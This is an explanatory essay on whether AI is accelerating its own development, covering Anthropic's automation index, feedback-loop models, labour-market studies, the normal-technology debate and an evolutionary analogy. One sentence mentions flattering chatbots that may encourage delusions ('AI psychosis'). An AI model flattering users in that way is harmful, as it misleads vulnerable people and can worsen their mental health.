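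Automated programming did not start the acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index, unless other developers were far ahead of Anthropic in using it. The index began to rise faster in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code, and Claude Code came out in February 2025. Automated programming could still have helped to maintain the acceleration.

Writing code is also only part of the work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress, especially when a machine can produce any number of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most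 of the time.

Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of all its AI research and development with its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. (Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

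This rise is steep, but the method leaves room for error. Anthropic based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. The border between AL3 and AL4 is also blurred, since it depends on whether a person directed the work closely or only supervised it. About two thirds of the work was just below that border in August, so slightly more generous ratings could raise the result by many percentage points. Raj says in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics.

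Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that research has become much faster. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the earlier time, making it 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the AL3 work, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

Spending records from OpenAI also show a sharp rise in use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a company chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers clearly found the tools useful enough to run them heavily, but the chart doesn't measure what their research produced.

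METR has tested the output more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models the already optimised program and a spending limit of $10,000, enough to pay for a speedup of about 4% at the human rate. The models made only small contributions. The comparison is a little unfair to them because they started late in the contest, after the easier improvements had been made. METR also regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain.

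Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers have remarked that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. An agent like this can produce a burst of progress when a laboratory first uses it, then much less once the easy improvements run out. A better agent can solve harder problems, so long-run progress depends on how quickly the agents improve compared with how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

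### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues turn this race into a formula. They ask when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is

(return to research) × r × (response of capability) > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the first term is 1. The last term is 6.5, because a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. The unknown is r, the proportional increase in research effort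 from a model that scores one point higher. The condition holds if r is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To see whether it does, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code and which scores 16 points lower. In early 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

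The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. Researchers' time is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a fourfold gain applies only to that third, the 9% falls to about 3%.

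The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and the response of capability comes from comparing many different models, in which more computing power and better methods tend to arrive together. Ho and colleagues' comparison within families of Meta's LLaMA models avoids much of that problem and implies that ten times the computing power adds about 9 points, where the economists' figure implies 15. Changing one assumption at a time gives these thresholds:

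| Assumption | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' own values | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% |
| Ten times the computing power adds 9 points | 26% |

With the faster estimates of algorithmic progress, the engineers' 9% would meet or exceed the threshold, but the more realistic 3% stays below it in every row. The conclusion that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself therefore looks sound for the period it covers, though comparing 9% with 15% makes the margin seem more exact than it is.

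A recent rise can also be obscured in an average over 16 points. If the engineers' productivity had doubled over the last four points, the gain over those four would be about 19% a point, while the average over all 16 would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think r is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A feedback loop below the threshold can still make progress faster than it would otherwise be, but the boost fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

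The calculation also leaves out money, the main way mass use could matter. The full model includes terms for the revenue that better models bring and the computing power it buys, but the economists have not yet estimated them. Their figures allow a rough estimate. Doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, or about four months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. If revenue triples each year, it grows by about 40% in those four months, which is not enough to pay for another doubling unless chips become cheaper or investors make up the difference. The 40% also overstates the effect of better models, because some of the growth comes from people who are only now starting to use AI. The revenue loop therefore looks too weak to sustain itself, but it adds to the research loop, and the two together could cross the threshold sooner than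 either would separately.

### The claim that progress sped up in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement, although others reserve that term for AI that builds its successor without human help.

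Amodei's account does not directly contradict Cunningham and colleagues, whose evidence on productivity dates from April, before the period he describes. It is harder to reconcile with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the rate of progress had doubled at the start of July, the best score would have been a little over 2 points above its trend by early September, but GPT-6 Astra was less than 1 point above it. However, a difference of 1 or 2 points is too small to show whether he is right, and Amodei can see models that his company has not released. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 over the same summer fit his account better, but they come from a single benchmark.

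A narrow acceleration could explain why the evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could speed up in programming and mathematics but not elsewhere. They also expect "growth spurts". If training a model depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI removes almost all of the computing needed for one, efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving until AI can help with the other.

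*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why the speed of progress alone is not enough to determine how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in the next cycle of development. The number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as rising investment, while the number is below 1. A smooth trend up to September 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2027, and forecasters would learn more from measuring how much each new model speeds up research.

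### Physical limits and deliberate delays

If chips or electricity run short, AI agents may produce plenty of ideas but lack the computing power to test them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They also cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms have brought most of their gains in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms cannot fully make up for a shortage of chips. Good training data could also run short, as could the judgement needed to choose which problems are worth pursuing.

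Anthropic has also begun to slow its own AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, a delay that could grow. The company also postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. According to UA.News, Amodei said that no safety incident caused the postponement. Anthropic is using the time to strengthen its safeguards and has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security.

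A two-week wait would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that the length of this loop is pivotal to how fast growth can become. If the loop takes three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 15%. The paper also finds that runaway growth, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

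The delays are only partial. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced the postponement. Any effect on capability should therefore appear in 2027 models rather than in 2026 scores.

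## Economic studies: what the spread has changed so far

Faster research inside AI companies has not yet visibly changed the pace of the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because they think several slow steps separate a better model from a richer society. Studies of pay, jobs and output mostly support their view of the timing so far, although the best ones cover the chatbots of 2024 rather than the agents of 2026.

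### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates the stages through which a technology takes effect, and Narayanan's slides give each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Innovation | Trials of how much a product helps its users | A capable model may still be unreliable |
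| Adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses carry risks |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Legal work shows how progress at one stage can stall at the next. A model that passes the bar exam is an advance in invention, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions, and a product for them must not make up cases. Even a reliable product may do little for clients, because if it makes documents cheaper to draft, both sides may draft more of them.

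Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. Narayanan thinks models have learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use them in real settings. Self-driving cars took decades to develop partly for this reason. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence emerges from a laboratory in relative isolation.

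Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* against mistaking deployment for diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but nearly a year after it put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Likewise, most American doctors use AI in some way, but the share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

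The example of reasoning models also counts to some extent against the argument that slow-changing habits delay adoption. Use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to pick the right model automatically. Earlier use had been low partly because few people opened the menu for choosing a model, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one release. Other obstacles are much harder to remove. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not replacing it are enormous and well known.

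The guide also explains why AI's spread feels faster than that of earlier technologies. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s practised at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to get cheaper. With AI, a new ability reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias, but they now think that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel much faster.

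Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology but still think its social effects are hard to predict. In their view, a technology's social effects depend on how people respond to it, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that flattering chatbots may encourage. Many people predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this has not materialised. They consider capabilities easier to predict than social effects, and say the effects that even today's models will have in three to five years are "anyone's guess".

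Narayanan and Kapoor have extended this view since 2025 but not changed its core. Their *At a glance* lists essays from 2026 that apply the framework to particular jobs, including *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that a change on the scale of electricity seems "pretty abnormal" even if it takes decades. Their disagreement is partly about the word "normal", since Narayanan agrees about the scale.

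### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electricity is their main example of a technology that brought much of its benefit only after people reorganised work. In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts. *AI's three stage revolution* describes how engineers later gave each machine its own motor. This removed the need for shafts and belts, so managers could arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory. Much of the benefit came from this new layout.

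Inc42's *AI And Electricity* shows roughly how long electricity took to spread. Electric power went on sale in 1882, and most of the basic technology existed by the early 1890s. Electricity supplied only 5% of power in 1900, then 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930. These figures lie fairly close to a logistic curve that takes about 30 years to climb from 10% to 90%.

AI may be ahead of electricity at the same age when both are measured by use rather than by how many have tried them. Americans used AI in 6.3% of their working hours in mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. The nearest equivalent for electricity is its share of power, which took 18 years from the first sale to reach a similar level. This comparison overstates AI's lead, because a person using a chatbot still does much of the work, while a motor supplied all the power attributed to it. Still, it suggests that AI's lead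 over earlier technologies doesn't come only from people trying it once.

Electrification is also only one of several possible precedents. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, gives equal weight to two others: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers eventually produced in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. If Krugman is right, productivity can surge without a technological break, and the gains from a real one can come late and end soon.

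The historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts all such comparisons. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, he argues that people who are uncertain about the present reach for historical parallels that end well. His examples are mostly political, such as the Cold War, but electricity fits the pattern because everyone knows that it made people richer. His objection is a reason to take less comfort from the analogy, but it is a weaker argument against the narrower claim that factories take a long time to reorganise.

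### Pay and hours in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where people use chatbots about as much as Americans do and employers can hire and dismiss workers fairly easily. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. They invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and did the same in late 2024. The second survey had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. The economists could link every response to monthly official records of the worker's pay, hours and occupation.

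They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not:

effect = (adopters' pay after − before) − (non-adopters' pay after − before)

For example, if adopters' pay rose by 8% and non-adopters' by 7%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as inflation. The method assumes that without chatbots, the pay of both groups would have changed by the same percentage.

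The estimates for pay and hours centred on zero and were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. The study's first version, from 2025, ruled out effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The economists found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, nor among people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains in productivity. An earlier abstract, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early adopters and for workplaces that had invested heavily.

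The work itself had changed more. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them for their job and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used them and 28% did so daily, while 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. About 8% of users at workplaces that did not promote chatbots, and 17% at those that did, reported new tasks such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. Of all users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their recorded hours did not fall.

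Pay did rise for one small group. Adopters were more likely than others to change occupation, and the pay of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter jobs for which they lack expertise. But ambitious people may be quicker to try a new tool and to look for a better job, so this link is weaker evidence of an effect than the main comparison.

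A gain in productivity could still be too small for the study to detect in pay. According to Narayanan's slides, people use AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people are about 25% more productive in the hours when they use AI. At that rate, American weekly users, who use it in about 16% of their hours, would get about 4% more done. If employers passed on a third of this, pay would rise by 1.3%, and the study could not rule out a rise of up to 2%. The Danish results are therefore strong evidence that AI had not transformed pay by the end of 2024, but only weak evidence against useful gains in productivity.

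Some American evidence points to higher pay. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared occupations by their exposure to language models, meaning how much of their work the models could affect, and found that earnings had risen in the highly exposed ones. This need not contradict the Danish result, because the Danish study compared users with non-users, while Chen and colleagues compared whole occupations, whose earnings can change for reasons other than AI.

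### Young workers

The strongest sign of harm to workers is a fall in employment among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in a Stanford study known as "Canaries" that employment of early-career workers in exposed American occupations had declined sharply since 2022. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This decline is compatible with the finding by Chen and colleagues, because average earnings in an occupation can rise without anyone getting a raise if employers hire fewer beginners.

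But exposure does not show whether an employer has used AI. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, and people can do many of them from home. If remote work makes beginners harder to train and supervise, employers may prefer people with experience, and the fall in hiring would be concentrated in the same occupations even without AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard could test the AI explanation more directly because they knew which employers had encouraged chatbot use. They found the same decline among young Danish workers in exposed occupations. But employers that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs more than other employers, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest differences. Companies were therefore probably not replacing beginners with the chatbots they had introduced.

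The Danish comparison does not fully rule out AI as a cause. Employers that have not yet introduced chatbots may still hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case adopters and non-adopters would show similar declines. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, while the latest American figures include more than a year of newer models. For now, remote work and other causes common to desk jobs remain serious alternative explanations, and the evidence doesn't establish how much of the decline is due to AI.

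### More code, and fewer signs of more output

The largest measured gains are in programming. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that the 802 developers they studied submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, at 2.09 times their baseline rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

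Amdahl's law offers one explanation for the difference. If writing code took 36% of the work behind a release and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole process would become 1.3 times as fast, because deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing it and getting approval would take as long as before. Developers may also be splitting their work into more and smaller changes, or spending the extra effort on improvements that do not need a new release. In either case, counting changes to code would exaggerate how much more software people get.

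There is even less evidence of change in company earnings. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their earnings, the same share as a year before. A yes-or-no question cannot detect growth in the size of an effect, so a company whose gain rose from 1% of earnings to 5% would count the same in both years. The flat share still suggests that few companies went from no effect to some effect during a year in which models improved a great deal.

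### Why large effects could still be on their way

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Humlum and Vestergaard compare their results to his remark and to the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls before it rises. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. It may sell 5% less for a while, and official statistics largely don't count the redesign as an investment, even though it could be worth a great deal later. But until productivity rises, a J-curve looks much the same as a technology with no effect.

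Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives another reason for delay. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The weak links are the tasks that people still do, so this is Amdahl's law applied to the whole economy. A simplified version of the idea assumes that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If machines do a share s of the work at no cost and people move to the rest, output becomes 1/(1 − s) times as large:

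| Share of work that machines take over | Output, compared with before | Extra growth if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1% a year |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% a year |

On these assumptions, automating the first fifth of all work adds about one percentage point a year to growth. That is about what broadband internet added to American growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten. Small early effects are therefore compatible with very large later ones, if machines can eventually do nearly everything.

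Jones's own expectations are more modest than the lower rows of the table. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks that growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links. He stresses that this is speculative and could take decades. (Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. The company first approached him about a job after he had finished the paper.)

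Output statistics may also miss part of what AI already does. They mostly count what people pay for, and about 95% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Someone who gets free help with a tax form is better off, but national income does not rise as a result. Krugman (2026), in *Technology and Social Change*, adds that a technology can change society profoundly even when its effect on output looks modest. The Bennett School's article notes that almost all the studies estimate how much AI raises productivity, and few examine what people will want from the extra output, although growth depends on both.

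The main reason for caution is that the tools have changed. The Danish records end two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, and most workers in the study used chatbots that answered one question at a time. An agent that completes a task on its own could replace labour in a way a chatbot does not. Studies of programmers give an early idea of how agents may affect other occupations, but programmers can test their output automatically and most office workers cannot.

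Even a growing benefit would be hard to see in national statistics at this stage. The share of American working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026. If each of those hours was 25% more productive, the total gain rose from about 1.0% to 1.6%. That adds about 0.3 points a year to growth, which is less than the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

### What the two camps expect

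Narayanan and Kapoor disagree sharply about AI's future with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before their essay. Scott Alexander, a member of that team, replied to the essay at length. He was surprised that it hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, which he considers decisive. He argued that if AI can improve itself quickly, a slow start is weak evidence about the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as regulation or the need for real-world experience.

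They also disagree about the limits of human ability. The original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think humans were near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they reject a biological view of human ability, and that people's abilities are special because people have mastered tools, including AI. If either prediction clearly failed, that would damage their view of what AI can do, though the economy could still absorb AI slowly.

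In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually, because automating one part of a job leaves another part as the bottleneck. They think models could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they would not be much surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight in 2029. They expect most people to still have jobs at the start of that year.

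Given the joint statement, the economic results of 2023 to 2026 are much less informative than they first appear. Both sides expected high benchmark scores and small changes in pay in these years, so these results give little reason to prefer one side to the other. The two sides disagree about what comes next. The *AI 2027* team, whose median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, expects dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world.

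According to the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. In their guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan had set an earlier test, saying he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, but people can easily disagree about how general such an assistant must be.

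The core of their thesis is harder to test. They describe it as a causal account of how technology affects society, one that many readers find almost tautological. It is consistent with both slow effects and surprising ones. The claim that the effects will take decades is much easier to test, because a few years of very fast growth would refute it.

### What a break in the economy would look like

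Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. The Danish study's records end before Amodei made his forecast, so the study does not test it.

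Anthropic has published three scenarios for growth, which Bennett School of Public Policy reports as 2.4% a year ("modest"), 5.4% ("substantial") and 15.4% ("extreme"). At these rates an economy doubles in about 29, 13 and 5 years. If the modest rate is the old trend, AI Impacts' formula gives the size of the jump after one year of extreme growth:

D = ln(1.154) / ln(1.024) − 1 = 5.0 years

One year of substantial growth would be a jump of only 1.2 years. Even the extreme scenario would therefore fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold in its first year, and after a second year AI Impacts would record a new, faster trend. A break in the economy would almost certainly be an acceleration rather than a jump, and distinguishing it from an ordinary boom would take several years of data.

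The studies so far therefore rule out the claim that chatbots had transformed pay or hours in exposed Danish jobs by the end of 2024, and they show no sign of anything like the extreme scenario. They provide much less evidence about a smaller acceleration that may have begun since.

These studies cannot settle whether AI itself departed from its earlier course, because pay and output mostly reflect how people have adapted to a technology rather than how much the technology has advanced. An economist who studied factory wages in 1900, when electricity supplied 5% of power, might have found no effect and wrongly concluded that the electric motor was nothing new. Conversely, if growth picks up in 2028, it may be because companies have finally reorganised their work around the models of 2025, so the growth would not prove that the models of 2028 were a leap.

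## Bursts of diversification in the history of life, and how predictable they were

Some who see a break in AI's development compare it to adaptive radiation, the rapid branching of one biological lineage into many forms suited to different ways of life. The comparison supports their case only if such bursts were sudden. Biologists disagree about whether they were, and about whether their outcomes could have been predicted.

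### What sets off a radiation

A radiation can start when a lineage gains a new trait, reaches a habitat with few competitors, or loses the competitors it had.

The Cambrian explosion is the best-known example of new traits leading to a burst of diversification. More than 500 million years ago, large animals appeared in great variety, including ancestors of the major animal groups alive today. The biologist Eliot Bush (2023) explains in Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* that oxygen levels had long been too low for large bodies, but that large organisms did not appear as soon as those levels rose. A large body needs cells that stick together, exchange signals and regulate their genes in complex ways, and these abilities evolved gradually. Animals that had them could burrow through sediment and hunt in new ways, which gave them new sources of food.

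Anoles, small Caribbean lizards, are an example of diversification in a new habitat. WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* reports that they separately evolved legs and tails of different lengths to suit particular habitats. Mammals are the usual example of diversification after the loss of competitors. They supposedly could not diversify until an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

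Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and Budd (2020), in *Impacts of speciation and extinction measured by an evolutionary decay clock*, tested how often bursts of diversification follow mass extinctions. They used machine learning on more than 1.27 million records from a shared fossil database to map which species had lived at the same time. Such a map makes it easy to see when many species appeared or disappeared at once.

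The two most extreme radiations occurred about 532 million years ago, near the start of the Cambrian period, and about 358 million years ago, near the start of the Carboniferous, when forests were spreading and vertebrates were moving onto land. According to Scientific American's *Earth’s Biodiversity Bursts Do Not Follow Expected Pattern*, neither was linked to a mass extinction. Of the five largest extinctions, only the worst, about 252 million years ago, was immediately followed by a radiation. After the extinction 440 million years ago, diversity took more than 20 million years to recover.

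Mammals and birds were also diversifying before the asteroid struck. The extinction may still have mattered to them, because a group can branch early but take over new roles only after its rivals have gone. In an interview, *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, the palaeontologists Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen say their colleagues still disagree about whether mass extinctions are fundamental transitions or interruptions of longer trends. They find some truth in both views.

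Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues also found that radiations help to drive out older species, which they call "destructive creation". On this evidence, a new way of life triggers radiations more reliably than the extinction of existing species does, though such extinctions may follow.

### How sudden the bursts were

A burst in the fossil record can take millions of years and may still look shorter than it was. Most species leave no fossil that anyone finds, so a group can exist for a long time before it enters the record. Suppose each species has a 1% chance per million years of leaving a fossil that someone finds. Over five million years, a group of three species has about a 14% chance of leaving at least one, while a group of 100 species has a 99% chance. The group will therefore seem to appear suddenly at about the time it becomes diverse.

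Molecular clocks can estimate when lineages split despite gaps in the fossil record. Biologists count the differences between the DNA of two living species and divide by the rate at which differences build up. If each lineage changes at 1% of its DNA positions every 10 million years, two species that differ at 10% of positions split about 50 million years ago. These clocks date the origin of many groups, including animals, to well before their first fossils. If those dates are right, the explosion followed a long period of evolution that left no known fossils.

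But the clock is accurate only if the assumed rate is. Suppose both lineages changed three times as fast during their first 10 million years and at the normal rate after that. They would reach the same 10% difference in 30 million years, but a clock that assumed a constant rate would still estimate 50 million. An early burst of change can therefore go undetected because it makes the group look older than it is.

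For example, one analysis placed the origin of trilobites, the armoured sea animals common in Cambrian rocks, in the earliest Cambrian, roughly 10 to 20 million years before the oldest fossils it included. *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* argues that this gap was probably much shorter because trilobites evolved quickly at first.

One reason to expect fast early evolution is that biologists mostly study groups that survived. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, explain why this matters with a simple model. Every species has the same constant chance of splitting in two and the same constant chance of dying out. A group that starts with a single species is in great danger, because one extinction ends it. If it happens to split early, it nearly doubles its chance of lasting. Among the groups that survive to the present, early splits are therefore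 much more common than among groups in general. The initial growth rate of the survivors is

R₀ = (2 − s)λ

where λ is the rate at which species split and s is the group's chance of surviving to the present.

In Budd and Mann's main example, species split at a rate λ of 0.5107 per million years and die out at a rate of 0.5, so the number of species should grow by only about 1% per million years. About 2.1% of groups survive for 500 million years. For those that do, the formula gives an initial growth rate of 1.01 per million years, nearly 100 times the expected rate. Growth then slows as the group becomes too large for luck to matter much. A biologist who looked only at survivors would see an explosion followed by a slowdown, although the chances of splitting and dying out had never changed.

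The same example shows how much the average rises when only surviving groups are counted. Steady growth at the underlying rate would produce about 210 species after 500 million years. That is also the average over all the groups in the model, including extinct ones, which count as zero. Since only 2.1% of groups survive, the survivors average about 10,000 species each.

The effect also applies after a mass extinction. Budd and Mann consider a group that would have had 1,000 living species if nothing had disturbed it. If an extinction halfway through leaves only one species and the group still survives, it should recover to about 240 species, compared with an expected three without the bias from survival. The effect is large only when an extinction reduces a group to a few percent of its species. The effect may also help explain slow recoveries, because groups that small often die out before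 they leave a fossil.

So an early burst in a surviving group does not need a special cause. This doesn't mean the Cambrian explosion was an illusion, because the model describes the number of species and implies little about their bodies. Erwin (2015), in *Was the Ediacaran—Cambrian radiation a unique evolutionary event?*, calls the extent of new body forms unique in the history of animals. *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian* cites studies suggesting that bodies and molecules both evolved considerably faster during the explosion than later. Survival bias could also produce some of this if bodies change faster when species split more often, but studies disagree on whether they do.

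The dates are also unsettled. In *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, Budd and Mann extended their argument to molecular clocks, saying the bias makes them systematically overestimate ages. A reply, *Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups*, objects that their model fixed too many quantities. It found that when chance played a larger part, the same constant rates produced a wide range of dates, some young and some much older. The models therefore do not rule out an early origin.

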